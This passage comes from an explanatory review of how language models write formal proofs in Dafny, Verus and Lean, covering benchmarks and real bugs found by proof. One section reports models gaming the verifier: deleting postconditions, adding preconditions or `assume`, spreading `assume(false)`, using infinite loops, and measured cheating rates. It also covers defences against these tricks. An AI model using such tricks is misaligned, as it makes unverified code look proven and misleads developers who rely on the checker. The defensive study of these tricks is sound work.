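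| VCG, Vempaty and colleagues | Request | Dafny specification, code and proof | Seven agents; compiles to Python or Rust |
| Lean agent, Tan | Specification | Lean code and proof | Repeated splitting into smaller goals |

Adding a proof to existing code is the narrowest task, but a model may change the code while doing it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loop that sets a sum to 0 on the first pass and adds an array element on every later pass. GPT-4 tended to move the assignment to 0 in front of the loop. The new version looks tidier, but it also adds the first element, which the original skipped. A proof of the new version would not apply to the code the developer runs.

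A model that writes both the code and its proof can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct. This makes the proof more likely to succeed, but the code may be slow because specifications rarely cover speed.

Aggarwal and colleagues went further and had one model write everything in the stage that prepared examples for AlphaVerus. Very few Verus programs existed, so the model translated Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. The model also wrote trivial programs, such as one that always returns an empty array, to expose specifications that had lost requirements in translation. If such a program satisfied the specification, the pipeline discarded the translation.

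Dividing the work among several agents helps some models and hurts others. In VCG, one agent breaks the problem into components and others write the specifications, code and proofs. Yang and colleagues compared VeruSAGE's planner with a general coding agent that had little more than a short prompt, the verifier and Verus's standard library. The older o4-mini proved 41% of the tasks with the planner and 17% with the general agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 67% with the planner and 81% with the general agent. The planner allows only small steps, and on one task Sonnet took ten of them to reach a correct proof, finishing after the 20-minute limit. With the general agent, it finished the same task in three tries and two and a half minutes.

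To handle long proofs in Lean, Tan's agent breaks a theorem into smaller claims and works on each separately, dividing them further if necessary. Lean suits this approach because it can check an outline in which `sorry` stands in for the missing proofs, so the agent can confirm that the claims would prove the theorem before proving the claims themselves. The agent can also look up definitions and lemmas, and a separate component stops proof attempts that aren't making progress. In a pilot, this setup raised an unchanged model's pass rate from 46% to 69%, but Tan reports weak results on tasks from a real cryptography library. Rango, a system for Rocq, retrieves relevant existing proofs as it works.

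Stopping a hopeless attempt early can save a lot of money. Yang and colleagues report that running Claude Opus 4.5 on one of the hardest Verus tasks cost more than $500 before it stopped without a solution.

### Changing the specification instead of the code

In a repair loop, any edit that removes the errors looks like success, whether or not it fixes the code. The faulty version of `Largest`, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, would verify (with suitable invariants) after any of these edits:

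- deleting the postcondition `ensures m in xs`
- adding a precondition that the list contains a number no smaller than 0
- writing `assume m in xs;` at the end of the method

None of them changes what the method returns. The added precondition makes the method formally correct by making its callers responsible for the problem, so the bug remains if nobody verifies the callers.

Such an edit can also look like a helpful correction. Li and colleagues repeated the Fibfib request with a typo, n − 4 in place of n − 3. The definition then fails at n = 3, because it refers to term −1. During the hidden repair loop, the model apparently added a rule that term 3 is 1. Dafny then accepted the definition, which was consistent but did not describe the sequence the user had in mind. The chatbot's summary mentioned the extra rule, which gave the user a chance to notice the typo.

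If a pipeline reuses its accepted programs as examples, a flaw in one can spread to later programs. Aggarwal and colleagues switched off AlphaVerus's filters for 100 translation tasks. The model first produced one program containing `assume(false)`, a statement that makes the verifier accept anything after it. That program became an example in later prompts, and soon the model was using the statement everywhere. With the statement blocked, the model used trivial specifications and a debugging option that permits infinite loops. A loop that never ends can't return a wrong result, so it satisfies any postcondition.

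### Freezing the specification and banning unproved assumptions

The main defence is to let the model write the code and the proof but not change the specification. AxDafny collects the `requires` and `ensures` lines from the original file and the model's version, and rejects the new file if any original line is missing. AutoVerus compares the parsed programs and also rejects changes to the Rust code, which would have caught GPT-4's rewritten loop.

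A check for missing lines does not catch every way to weaken a specification. The comparison Breen and colleagues describe allows new lines because helper methods need their own specifications, so it would not by itself stop the model from adding a precondition to the main method. The model could also leave a postcondition in place but redefine one of its predicates to be always true. AxDafny uses a second model to look for such tricks. It is safer to keep the specification and its definitions in a file the model cannot edit, and to accept only a method body and separate lemmas from the model.

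A frozen specification is no use if the model can assume what it should prove, so pipelines also search the file for constructs that skip the proof. AxDafny bans four of them:

- `assume`, which makes the verifier take a claim for granted
- `{:axiom}`, which does the same for a whole specification
- `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off for part of the program
- `{:extern}`, which marks code as implemented elsewhere

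Verus has its own equivalents, and in Lean the dangers are `sorry` and new axioms. A list of banned words can easily miss something, as happened with infinite loops in AlphaVerus. Checking axioms is more reliable in Lean, which can list every axiom a theorem depends on so that the pipeline can reject any unexpected ones.

Without a tool to detect cheating, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When Yang and colleagues gave the models such a tool and told them to run it before finishing, all the rates fell below 1.5%. Most of the remaining cases occurred when the model could not find a proof. A pipeline should also run the check itself, because a model may not follow the instruction.

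To catch specifications that the proof never uses, VCG requires at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function from the separate specification file. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check. The check is crude, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. It rejects a good postcondition that is written out in full and accepts one that uses a predicate that is always true. VCG also runs the examples from the request, which can expose some of the remaining errors.

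Even when a specification is frozen, a model can exploit gaps in it. Tan trained models to write Dafny code and rewarded them when the code verified. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems.

Sometimes the specification is wrong and should be changed. Sonnet 4.5 worked on unfinished proofs from Atmosphere, an operating system written in Rust. According to one lemma, removing the first element of a non-empty list leaves a list that does not contain that element. After several failed proofs, the model found the counterexample [1, 1] and suggested requiring that the list have no duplicates. Yang and colleagues report that it proposed changes to five lemmas in that file and that human experts confirmed all five. A pipeline with a frozen specification therefore needs a way for the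 model to report a suspected error so that a person can decide whether to change the specification.

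## How often do current models produce a proof that the checker accepts?

Requiring proofs is practical only if models can usually produce one for correct code. By October 2026, the best systems could prove nearly every short program correct when they were given a sound specification and could run the checker many times. Published success rates still range from 7% to 100%, mainly because benchmarks differ in what they give the model, what it has to write and how many attempts it gets.

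### What the model gets and what it must supply

The narrowest task is to prove code that already exists. DafnyBench removes the loop invariants and assertions from 782 verified Dafny programs, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to verify each program again. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin et al., 2026) sets a similar task on a larger scale, with 500 Lean proof obligations from real repositories, where a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas in many other files.

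In the vericoding benchmark, the model gets only a specification and writes both the code and the proof, in Dafny, Verus or Lean.

Other benchmarks also test whether the model can write the specification. *Verina* (2025) has 189 Lean tasks, each with a description and a reference specification, program and proof, so researchers can test the steps separately or together. *Clever* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161 Lean problems. For each one, the model must write a specification from a description without seeing the reference specification, then prove that the two specifications are equivalent. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

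*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. A model can start from the plain-language problem and produce a specification, Rust code and a Verus proof, or do just one of these steps. The problems are not a random sample of programming work. Xie and colleagues excluded those that need floating-point numbers or complex data structures, and those that a coding agent and a human expert could not verify in about 40 minutes.

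*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a Python program. The model writes a Lean version of it, decides which theorems express its correctness, and tries to prove them. The benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results cover 176 reference files.

### The baseline of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models five attempts at most of the tasks in the vericoding benchmark and returned the checker's errors after each failure. They report that 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model in Dafny, where it solved 67.5% of tasks. GPT-5 was the best in Verus and Lean, where it solved 30.9% and 17.9%.

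The paper's 96% on DafnyBench also counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. Bursuc and colleagues compare the 96% with 68% from June 2024, but that was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus. The improvement between single models is therefore about 21 percentage points, not 28.

Weak specifications also inflate success rates. In a small random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from the original language. The effect was larger for Tan's models, which had reached 58.1% partly by exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new training run raised the success rate only from 9.7% to 31.1%. The training method also changed, so the filtering does not account for the whole difference.

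### The best results in 2026

The systems' own developers reported many of the highest scores. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Rust-Prover, a verifier built by their company, Asymptotic. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores for the company's own prover and for Aristotle, a prover from another company, Harmonic. By contrast, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), who are university researchers, tested outside companies' models on CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*.

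| Benchmark | Task | Language | System | Result | Date | Budget | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore annotations | Dafny | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | June 2026 | 20 attempts | Breen and colleagues (self-reported) |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Code and proof | Dafny | AxDafny | 56.4% | June 2026 | 20 attempts | Breen and colleagues (self-reported) |
| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Dafny; Verus; Lean | Claude Opus 4.1; GPT-5; GPT-5 | 67.5%; 30.9%; 17.9% | September 2025 | 5 attempts (10 on one small set) | Bursuc and colleagues (benchmark's authors) |
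| Verina | Not specified | Lean | Aleph Prover; Aristotle | 100%; 96.8% | May 2026 | Not stated | Logical Intelligence (self-reported for Aleph) |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Proof | Lean | Aleph Prover; Aristotle | 94%; 69% | May 2026 | Not stated | Logical Intelligence (self-reported for Aleph) |
| CLEVER, 78 sound tasks | Code and proof | Lean | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | May 2026 | One agent run | Sosso and colleagues |
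| CLEVER, all 161 tasks | Specification, code and proof | Lean | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 37% | May 2026 | Up to three runs for the specification, one for the code | Sosso and colleagues |
| VeriBench | Lean code, theorems and proofs from Python | Lean | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 24% of its own theorems proved | 2026 | One hour | Miranda and colleagues (benchmark's authors) |
| VeriContest | Proof | Verus | GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | May 2026 | One attempt | Xie and colleagues (benchmark's authors) |
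| VeriContest | Specification, code and proof | Verus | GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | May 2026 | One attempt | Xie and colleagues (benchmark's authors) |
| VeriContest, translated | Proof | Lean | Rust-Prover with Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | October 2026 | 3 hours and 40 official checks per theorem | Serbanuta and colleagues (self-reported) |

Logical Intelligence says that Verina's authors confirmed the results on that benchmark and that the VeriSoftBench scores come from the official leaderboard.

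Several things changed in the five months between the 13.8% and 100% results on VeriContest. GPT-5.5 had to write a complete Verus proof in one answer. Claude Opus 5.5 worked as an agent in Lean and could run Lean any number of times between official checks. It passed the first official check on 71% of the theorems, but it had usually tested and revised its proof by then, so this figure is not comparable with a first attempt by GPT-5.5.

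Rust-Prover translates the code and its specification into Lean, where each specification becomes one or more theorems, for a total of 1,325 theorems across 1,007 problems. A typical task is to reverse the digits of an integer. The program removes digits from the end of `cur` and appends them to `res`, so for 123 the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found an invariant for this loop: reversing what remains of `cur` and appending it to `res` always gives the final answer. The complete proof was about 150 lines of Lean and took two minutes and three official checks. Across all the theorems, the median time was 3.4 minutes and the median cost was $1.20.

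An accepted proof here is about the Lean translation, so it covers the Rust program only if the translation is right. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated programs for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the Rust code. Their check of the translated specifications was weaker for 349 problems, where the test suites were inconclusive and an AI agent reviewed the specifications, partly by sampling. The benchmark's own Verus proofs had also been public for months, so they could have been in a model's training data, although the agents did not see them during the run.

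With the same setup, success still depends on the model. On ten of the theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest, where it proved eight.

Repeated attempts also account for much of the progress on DafnyBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 92.7% with AxDafny's repair loop, with most of the gain in the first five rounds. Breen and colleagues report that this beats the strongest earlier result by 6.5 points, but it is about 3.5 points above the 89% for Claude Opus 4.1.

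AxDafny scores lower when it has to write the code as well as the proof. On LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 competition problems with Dafny specifications, it solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. The scores are lower partly because these problems are harder than most of DafnyBench.

Specialised provers do not have a clear advantage over general coding agents. In a preliminary comparison on the sound parts of CLEVER and Verina, Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Code did best at writing proofs, with Aristotle close behind. Models trained to write a whole Lean proof in one go did much worse.

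### Why success rates differ by language

The vericoding benchmark includes versions of Verina's problems in all three languages. At least one of the nine models solved 87% of them in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean.

One reason is that a model has to write more of the proof in Lean than in Dafny, where Z3 proves most steps automatically. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, but the models in this experiment saw them only after each of their five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the Lean in the models' training data was mainly mathematics, with few proofs that programs are correct.

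Verus also uses Z3, but it checks Rust code, whose integers have a fixed size. Its proofs must rule out overflows like the one in Java's binary search, which cannot occur with Dafny's unbounded `int`. The model must also convert correctly between Rust's types and the mathematical types in the specification. A lower rate in Verus is therefore partly due to its stronger guarantee.

Scarce training data alone cannot explain the ranking. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files, yet models did best in Dafny.

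Some of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. About a quarter of the Lean tasks are NumPy functions whose specifications use a new Lean feature, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without these functions, the combined rates would be about 40% in Verus and 33% in Lean, much closer than the published 44% and 27%. On problems adapted from HumanEval, the rates were 93% in Dafny and 8% in Lean, but the Lean versions came from CLEVER, a benchmark in which Sosso and colleagues later found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings.

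The 2026 results suggest that Lean's low scores were due more to the models and the small number of attempts than to the language. They do not support a new ranking, because the tasks and budgets differ.

### From one function to a repository

Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes two sets of Verus tasks. The average task in Verus-Bench has about 30 lines of code and needs about 10 lines of proof. The average task in VeruSAGE-Bench, which comes from eight verified systems, has about 950 lines of code and needs about 50 lines of proof. The code is about thirty times longer but the proof is only about five times longer, so much of the extra work is finding the few relevant definitions and lemmas.

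The results on VeriSoftBench support this explanation. Xin and colleagues found that models succeed less often when a proof depends on more layers of the repository, and more often when they are given a selection of relevant context. Aristotle dropped from 96.8% on Verina to 69% on VeriSoftBench, and Aleph from 100% to 94%. Models can therefore complete proofs in repositories, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 81% on VeruSAGE-Bench had already suggested, although Tan's early results on a cryptography library were weak.

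Even these tasks leave out much of the work of verifying a repository. The model proves one obligation at a time in a project that people have already set up for verification, with specifications for the surrounding code. An ordinary web application has none of this, so a model asked to prove one function correct would first need specifications for everything the function calls.

### When the model also writes the specification

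On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.2% and an accepted proof for 13.8%. It completed all three steps for 6.8%. If success at each step were independent of the others, the rate would be

$$0.975 \times 0.572 \times 0.138 \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%, close to the actual result. With a prover that never failed, the same calculation gives about 56%. Better proving alone would therefore leave the specification as the main obstacle.

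Some of the drop on CLEVER comes from the scoring. For the 80 problems with sound references, Claude Code wrote an acceptable specification for 77 in at least one of two runs, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 61. Many of the remaining specifications were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description, such as one that didn't make clear what should happen at the edge of the allowed inputs. Under CLEVER's own rule, Claude Code completed 59 of the 161 tasks from start to finish, compared with 1 in the original evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit.

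When Claude Code was allowed to prove its code against a specification it wrote itself, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. But this count depends on Claude Code's own judgement that its specification was valid, which Sosso and colleagues checked by inspection.

Scores on VeriBench are much lower. Lean accepted every file from Codex and Claude Code, but these files could contain `sorry`. On average, Codex proved only 24% of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code proved 11%. Stanford's launch post shows one such file, which defines addition and passes two tests, but states without proving the theorem that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

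The theorems that agents wrote for VeriBench also rarely matched those in the reference files, with an average match of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both agents. A Claude model assigned these ratings, and Miranda and colleagues did not calibrate it against human ratings. About 43% of the theorems in the reference files are also unproved. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents leave proofs unfinished than that they choose the wrong theorems.

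### What a failed proof costs

When a benchmark supplies the code, every program in it is known to have a proof, so a model's failure rate shows how often a proof requirement would reject correct programs. AxDafny failed to prove 57 of DafnyBench's 782 programs (about 7%). GPT-5.5, given one attempt per program, failed to prove 86% of the programs in VeriContest.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct, and a faithful specification is available for each. A proof requirement then refuses all 20 wrong programs. If the prover succeeds on 93% of the correct ones, the requirement accepts about 74 programs and refuses 26, of which 6 are correct. If it succeeds on only 14%, the requirement accepts 11 and refuses 89, of which 69 are correct. In general, if a share *c* of the programs is correct and the prover succeeds on a share *p* of those, the share of refused programs that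 are correct is

$$\frac{c(1-p)}{c(1-p) + (1-c)}$$

When the prover is weak, a refusal is little evidence that the code is wrong. Developers who find that most refused programs work would have good reason to start ignoring refusals, including refusals of programs that have bugs.

Serbanuta and colleagues repeated their run with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, which proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved the other 179. A pipeline that stopped after Luna would have rejected code whose proofs Opus could find. The recorded cost was $643 for the combined run and $1,792 for Opus alone, but the $643 omits some Luna sessions that left no cost record. The median time per proof rose from about 3 minutes to 32, partly because of interruptions.

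More attempts do not help if the specification is wrong. In 15 of CLEVER's faulty references, the author wrote "and" where "if ... then" was needed. For `Largest`, the mistake would look like this:

```lean
xs ≠ [] ∧ largest xs ∈ xs    -- wrong
xs ≠ [] → largest xs ∈ xs    -- intended
```

The intended line states that if the list is not empty, the result is in the list. The wrong line also asserts that the list is not empty. A theorem that asserts this for every list is false for the empty list, whatever the program returns, so the checker rejects every correct program.

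Sosso and colleagues let their agents report that a task was impossible, with an argument or a counterexample. When Claude Code had to prove code against the reference, it reported 48 of the 161 tasks as impossible and attributed 42 of those to a faulty specification. The audit confirmed a fault in the specification in all 42. An agent without this option would have used up its budget, and the correct code would have counted as undecided.

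For a few programs, nobody knows whether a proof exists. One CLEVER task is to list the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program is easy to write, but a proof that it always finishes would prove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. To get the program accepted, someone would have to weaken the specification, for example by requiring a correct list only when the program finishes.

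## Has proof found bugs in real software that review and fuzzing missed?

Attempts to prove software correct have exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, some of them in widely used libraries. People wrote most of the code involved, so these cases don't show how often the method catches a model's mistakes. It is also hard to tell how much the proof itself contributed, because writing down exactly what the code should do can be enough to expose a bug.

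### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

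To fuzz a library, developers write a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. This fuzz test already implies a specification, which is that the program must not crash on any bytes it receives. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude proved such statements for every input of up to 64 MB:

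$$\forall b.\; |b| \le 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the fuzz test does not crash on } b$$

A fuzzer can only sample these inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of just 16 bytes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Fuzzers do much better than random guessing because they keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those. But they can't show that no bad input is left.

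Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, lists a total of 239 entry points (functions where a fuzz test enters a library) and about 180 million lines of proof. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET reports 18,000 machine instructions for a program of that kind, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

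These theorems are mostly about memory safety, a much weaker property than correctness. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy them. So would the first version of `Largest`, which returns 0 for a list of negative numbers but never crashes. A proof requirement based only on fuzz tests would therefore miss many hallucinated bugs.

Two smaller parts of the project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. The project also generated an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases. This part bears most directly on LLM-written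 code, but the agreement rate does not distinguish mistakes the proof caught from mistakes the model never made.

### What the hundreds of errors amount to

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them, as OpenNET reports. РБК-Украина describes five:

- a counter that can drop below zero, which could cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression
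- a fault in an image decoder that takes about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger
- an out-of-range read that depends on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser
- a logic error that bypasses a restriction on loading files

The libexpat bug is a buffer overflow with a public identifier, CVE-2026-56132. Fuzzers are bad at finding bugs like the one in the image decoder because they mostly try short inputs, but few users are likely to run into it either. A proof that the code never crashes would not rule out the logic error, so either some of the fuzz tests also checked results, or Claude noticed the error while reading the code for a proof.

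Neither press report breaks down the hundreds by severity or gives the number that the libraries' maintainers confirmed, which could be much smaller. In a separate project, Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to look for vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers an analysis of the results by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November 2026, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in its public register. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool cURL, analysed 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

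Errors found through proofs may be more likely to be confirmed, because each one should come with a stated property that the code violates. But a maintainer still has to decide whether the violation matters and whether to accept the proposed fix. Claude repaired the faulty code and then formally verified the repaired version, so users benefit only if maintainers adopt the repair.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for the RISC-V processor architecture, with all the library code built into one file and running in a simulated Linux environment. They also assume that the hardware works correctly. Because the theorems are about machine code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct, and nobody has to rewrite the library in a language designed for verification. However, most computers that use these libraries have a different kind of processor and run separately compiled machine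 code, which the proofs do not cover.

### Four bugs in a blockchain

Category Labs, which builds the Monad blockchain, describes individual bugs in much more detail. As far as its account shows, people wrote the faulty designs and code. The engineers later tested whether models could find the same bugs.

Monad decides on the order of transactions before it executes them. The part that accepts transactions, called consensus, sees account balances that are three blocks old. By the time a transaction executes, its sender may have spent the money needed for the fee. Execution then stops and the chain halts, so Monad reserves up to 10 MON (its currency) per account for fees. The central property is fee solvency:

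$$\text{consensus accepts } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{balance}(\text{sender of } t) \ge \text{fee}(t) \text{ when } t \text{ executes}$$

The engineers started proving this in Rocq in 2025, when they had a design document but no code to fuzz. The proof was about a model of the design and took four person-weeks to write by hand.

It exposed the first bug. In the draft design, execution checked whether a transaction had used up its sender's reserve, but not whether it had used up anyone else's. Suppose Alice has 10 MON and has let a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) act for her account. Bob's transaction calls that contract, which sends all her money elsewhere. The check passes because Bob still has his reserve. If Alice's own transaction comes next, she can't pay its fee, even though consensus has already accepted it. The fix was to check every account that the transaction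 changed, except smart contracts.

The second bug was in a proposal to let users choose their own reserve, with changes taking effect three blocks later. For three blocks after a change took effect, consensus could accept a transaction whose sender couldn't pay, presumably because the balances it uses are out of date. Say Alice has 50 MON and raises her reserve from 10 to 50 in block 100, so the change takes effect in block 103. The consensus check for block 104 uses her balance after block 101, which is still 50, and treats all of it as reserved. But block 102 enforced only the old reserve of 10, so she may have already spent 40. Formal verification exposed this bug too before anyone had implemented the feature.

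Another bug was in C++ code that computes a hash of stored data. The code passed the hash function a pointer to one 32-byte array and expected it to read on into the next array. The arrays are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard does not allow a program to use a pointer into one array to read the other. Doing so is undefined behaviour, which the compiler may assume never happens. The engineers found the bug while proving that the C++ code matched their model.

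They demonstrate the danger with a small program that has two arrays. It writes 123 to the first position of the second array, then runs a loop one step past the end of the first, which overwrites the 123 with 0. When they compiled it with optimisation in GCC 15, a standard compiler, the memory contained 0 but the function returned 123. The compiler gave no warning and reused the old value because it had assumed that the loop could not reach the second array.

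Proof did not catch the remaining bug, which crashed one node on Monad's test network. Monad executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks whether those balances were close enough to the real ones. A recent change had relaxed this check, so that a transaction might record only that it needed "at least 15 MON". The code for the reserve, which other developers were writing at the same time, still relied on the exact balance. Suppose a transaction spends 15 MON from a provisional balance of 30. This appears to leave 15, which is enough for the reserve. If the real starting balance is 20, the check still passes because 20 is more than 15, but only 5 MON remain.

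The engineers had already proved the model correct, but not the C++ function that was supposed to implement it. Category Labs argues that a proof of the function would have caught the bug, since the obvious specification rules out such a bug. That is plausible, but the crash happened before there was any such proof.

### What the models found with and without a specification

Between January and June 2026, Category Labs gave the faulty designs and code to several models. "Review" in the table means that the model received the design or code without a formal specification or proof.

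| Bug | Model | Task | Found the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender's reserve checked | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review | No |
| Delayed change of reserve | GPT-5.2 | Search for a counterexample, after proving a design of its own in Rocq | Yes |
| Delayed change of reserve | GPT-5.4 | Review | Yes |
| Delayed change of reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Review | No |
| Delayed change of reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rocq proof attempt | Yes |
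| Delayed change of reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review | No |
| Delayed change of reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review with an old Rocq proof of another design | Yes |
| Delayed change of reserve | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review | Yes |
| Provisional balance | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review, repeated | No |
| Provisional balance | Claude Opus 4.8 | Proof sketch from a Rocq specification | No |
| Provisional balance | Claude Opus 4.8 | Search for a counterexample to the same specification | Yes |
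| Undefined behaviour in C++ | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review for undefined behaviour | No |

The trials on the provisional balance are the most informative. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug when it reviewed the C++ code alongside the design document. When given a Rocq specification of the function and asked for an informal proof, it produced a bogus one. The engineers then asked it, in the same conversation, to look for a counterexample to the specification, and it found the bug before anyone had proved anything.

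GPT-5.2 also needed an explicit request for a counterexample. It had proved its own version of the configurable reserve correct and noted that the design document's version was more permissive, but it did not say that the document's version was unsafe until the engineers asked for a counterexample. It found one on the first attempt.

Category Labs reports that agents often spend days trying to prove something false, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Its engineers therefore write the specification, ask for counterexamples, fix the design and ask again before starting the proof. This is a good reason to change the pipeline described earlier, which searches for a failing input only after proof attempts have used up the budget.

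The trials are weak evidence that formal material makes models better at finding bugs. For the delayed change of reserve, models found the bug in all three trials with Rocq material and two of the four without it. If the material made no difference, a split this favourable would occur by chance two times in seven. Category Labs says its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and newer models may have seen some of its earlier proofs or discussions in training. It also has a commercial interest in Monad looking safe, and it chose bugs to illustrate what models miss.

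The comparison on the provisional balance is also flawed, because the model in the successful attempt had both a formal specification and an explicit request for a counterexample, while the failed review had neither. A fairer test would state the property in plain English and ask for a counterexample to that, which quite possibly would have worked too.

Plain review did find some problems. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the first bug but found another in the same document that let some accounts empty their reserve too soon. A manual review had caught that bug before the Rocq proof did. Opus also missed the undefined behaviour but found a different bug in a function that nobody had proved correct. An internal review at Category Labs found that execution was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. These cancellations don't violate fee solvency, so the proof of that property could not have exposed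 them.

The Monad proofs also have gaps. They assume seven properties of the system that executes smart contracts, and the engineers have not yet verified the Rust code for the part of the reserve check that runs in consensus.

### How much a stated rule helps without a proof

A larger experiment supports the idea that knowing the rule matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find logic bugs, which break a rule the program should follow but rarely cause a crash. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the fixed and unfixed versions behaved differently, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously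 undisclosed flaws* (2026). In half of the trials, the model also received the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of actual inputs and uses a solver to work out which inputs lead to which execution paths. In the experiment, review and informal proof found nearly every bug once the model had the rule. None of the four methods involves a machine-checked proof, so the experiment does not compare formal verification with review.

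The researchers knew about the bugs when they supplied the rules, so each rule was also a hint about where to look. A specification written in advance contains many rules, and nobody knows which one the code breaks, so the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller. Some of the bugs may also have been in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024 without seeing any code. Recall doesn't easily explain the gain, since the same model did both sets of trials, although a rule might also have helped it recall a bug.

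The same methods found new bugs in software that many people had already reviewed. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run, and several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. One of the Rust issues let the compiler accept supposedly safe code that used memory after releasing it. An agent reviewing code found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine. So a model apparently doesn't need a proof checker to find bugs that others have missed.

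### Amazon's separate counts for Cedar

Before language models could do much of this work, Amazon's developers kept separate counts of the bugs they found by proof and by testing while building Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They wrote a simplified model of Cedar and proved properties of it, but did not prove the production code, which is in Rust. They checked that code with differential testing, running it and the model on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

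*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the developers found four bugs through proofs, all in the component that checks access rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. They found another 21 through testing. Some of those came from property-based testing, which checks a stated property on random inputs. The developers used it for parts of Cedar that had no model.

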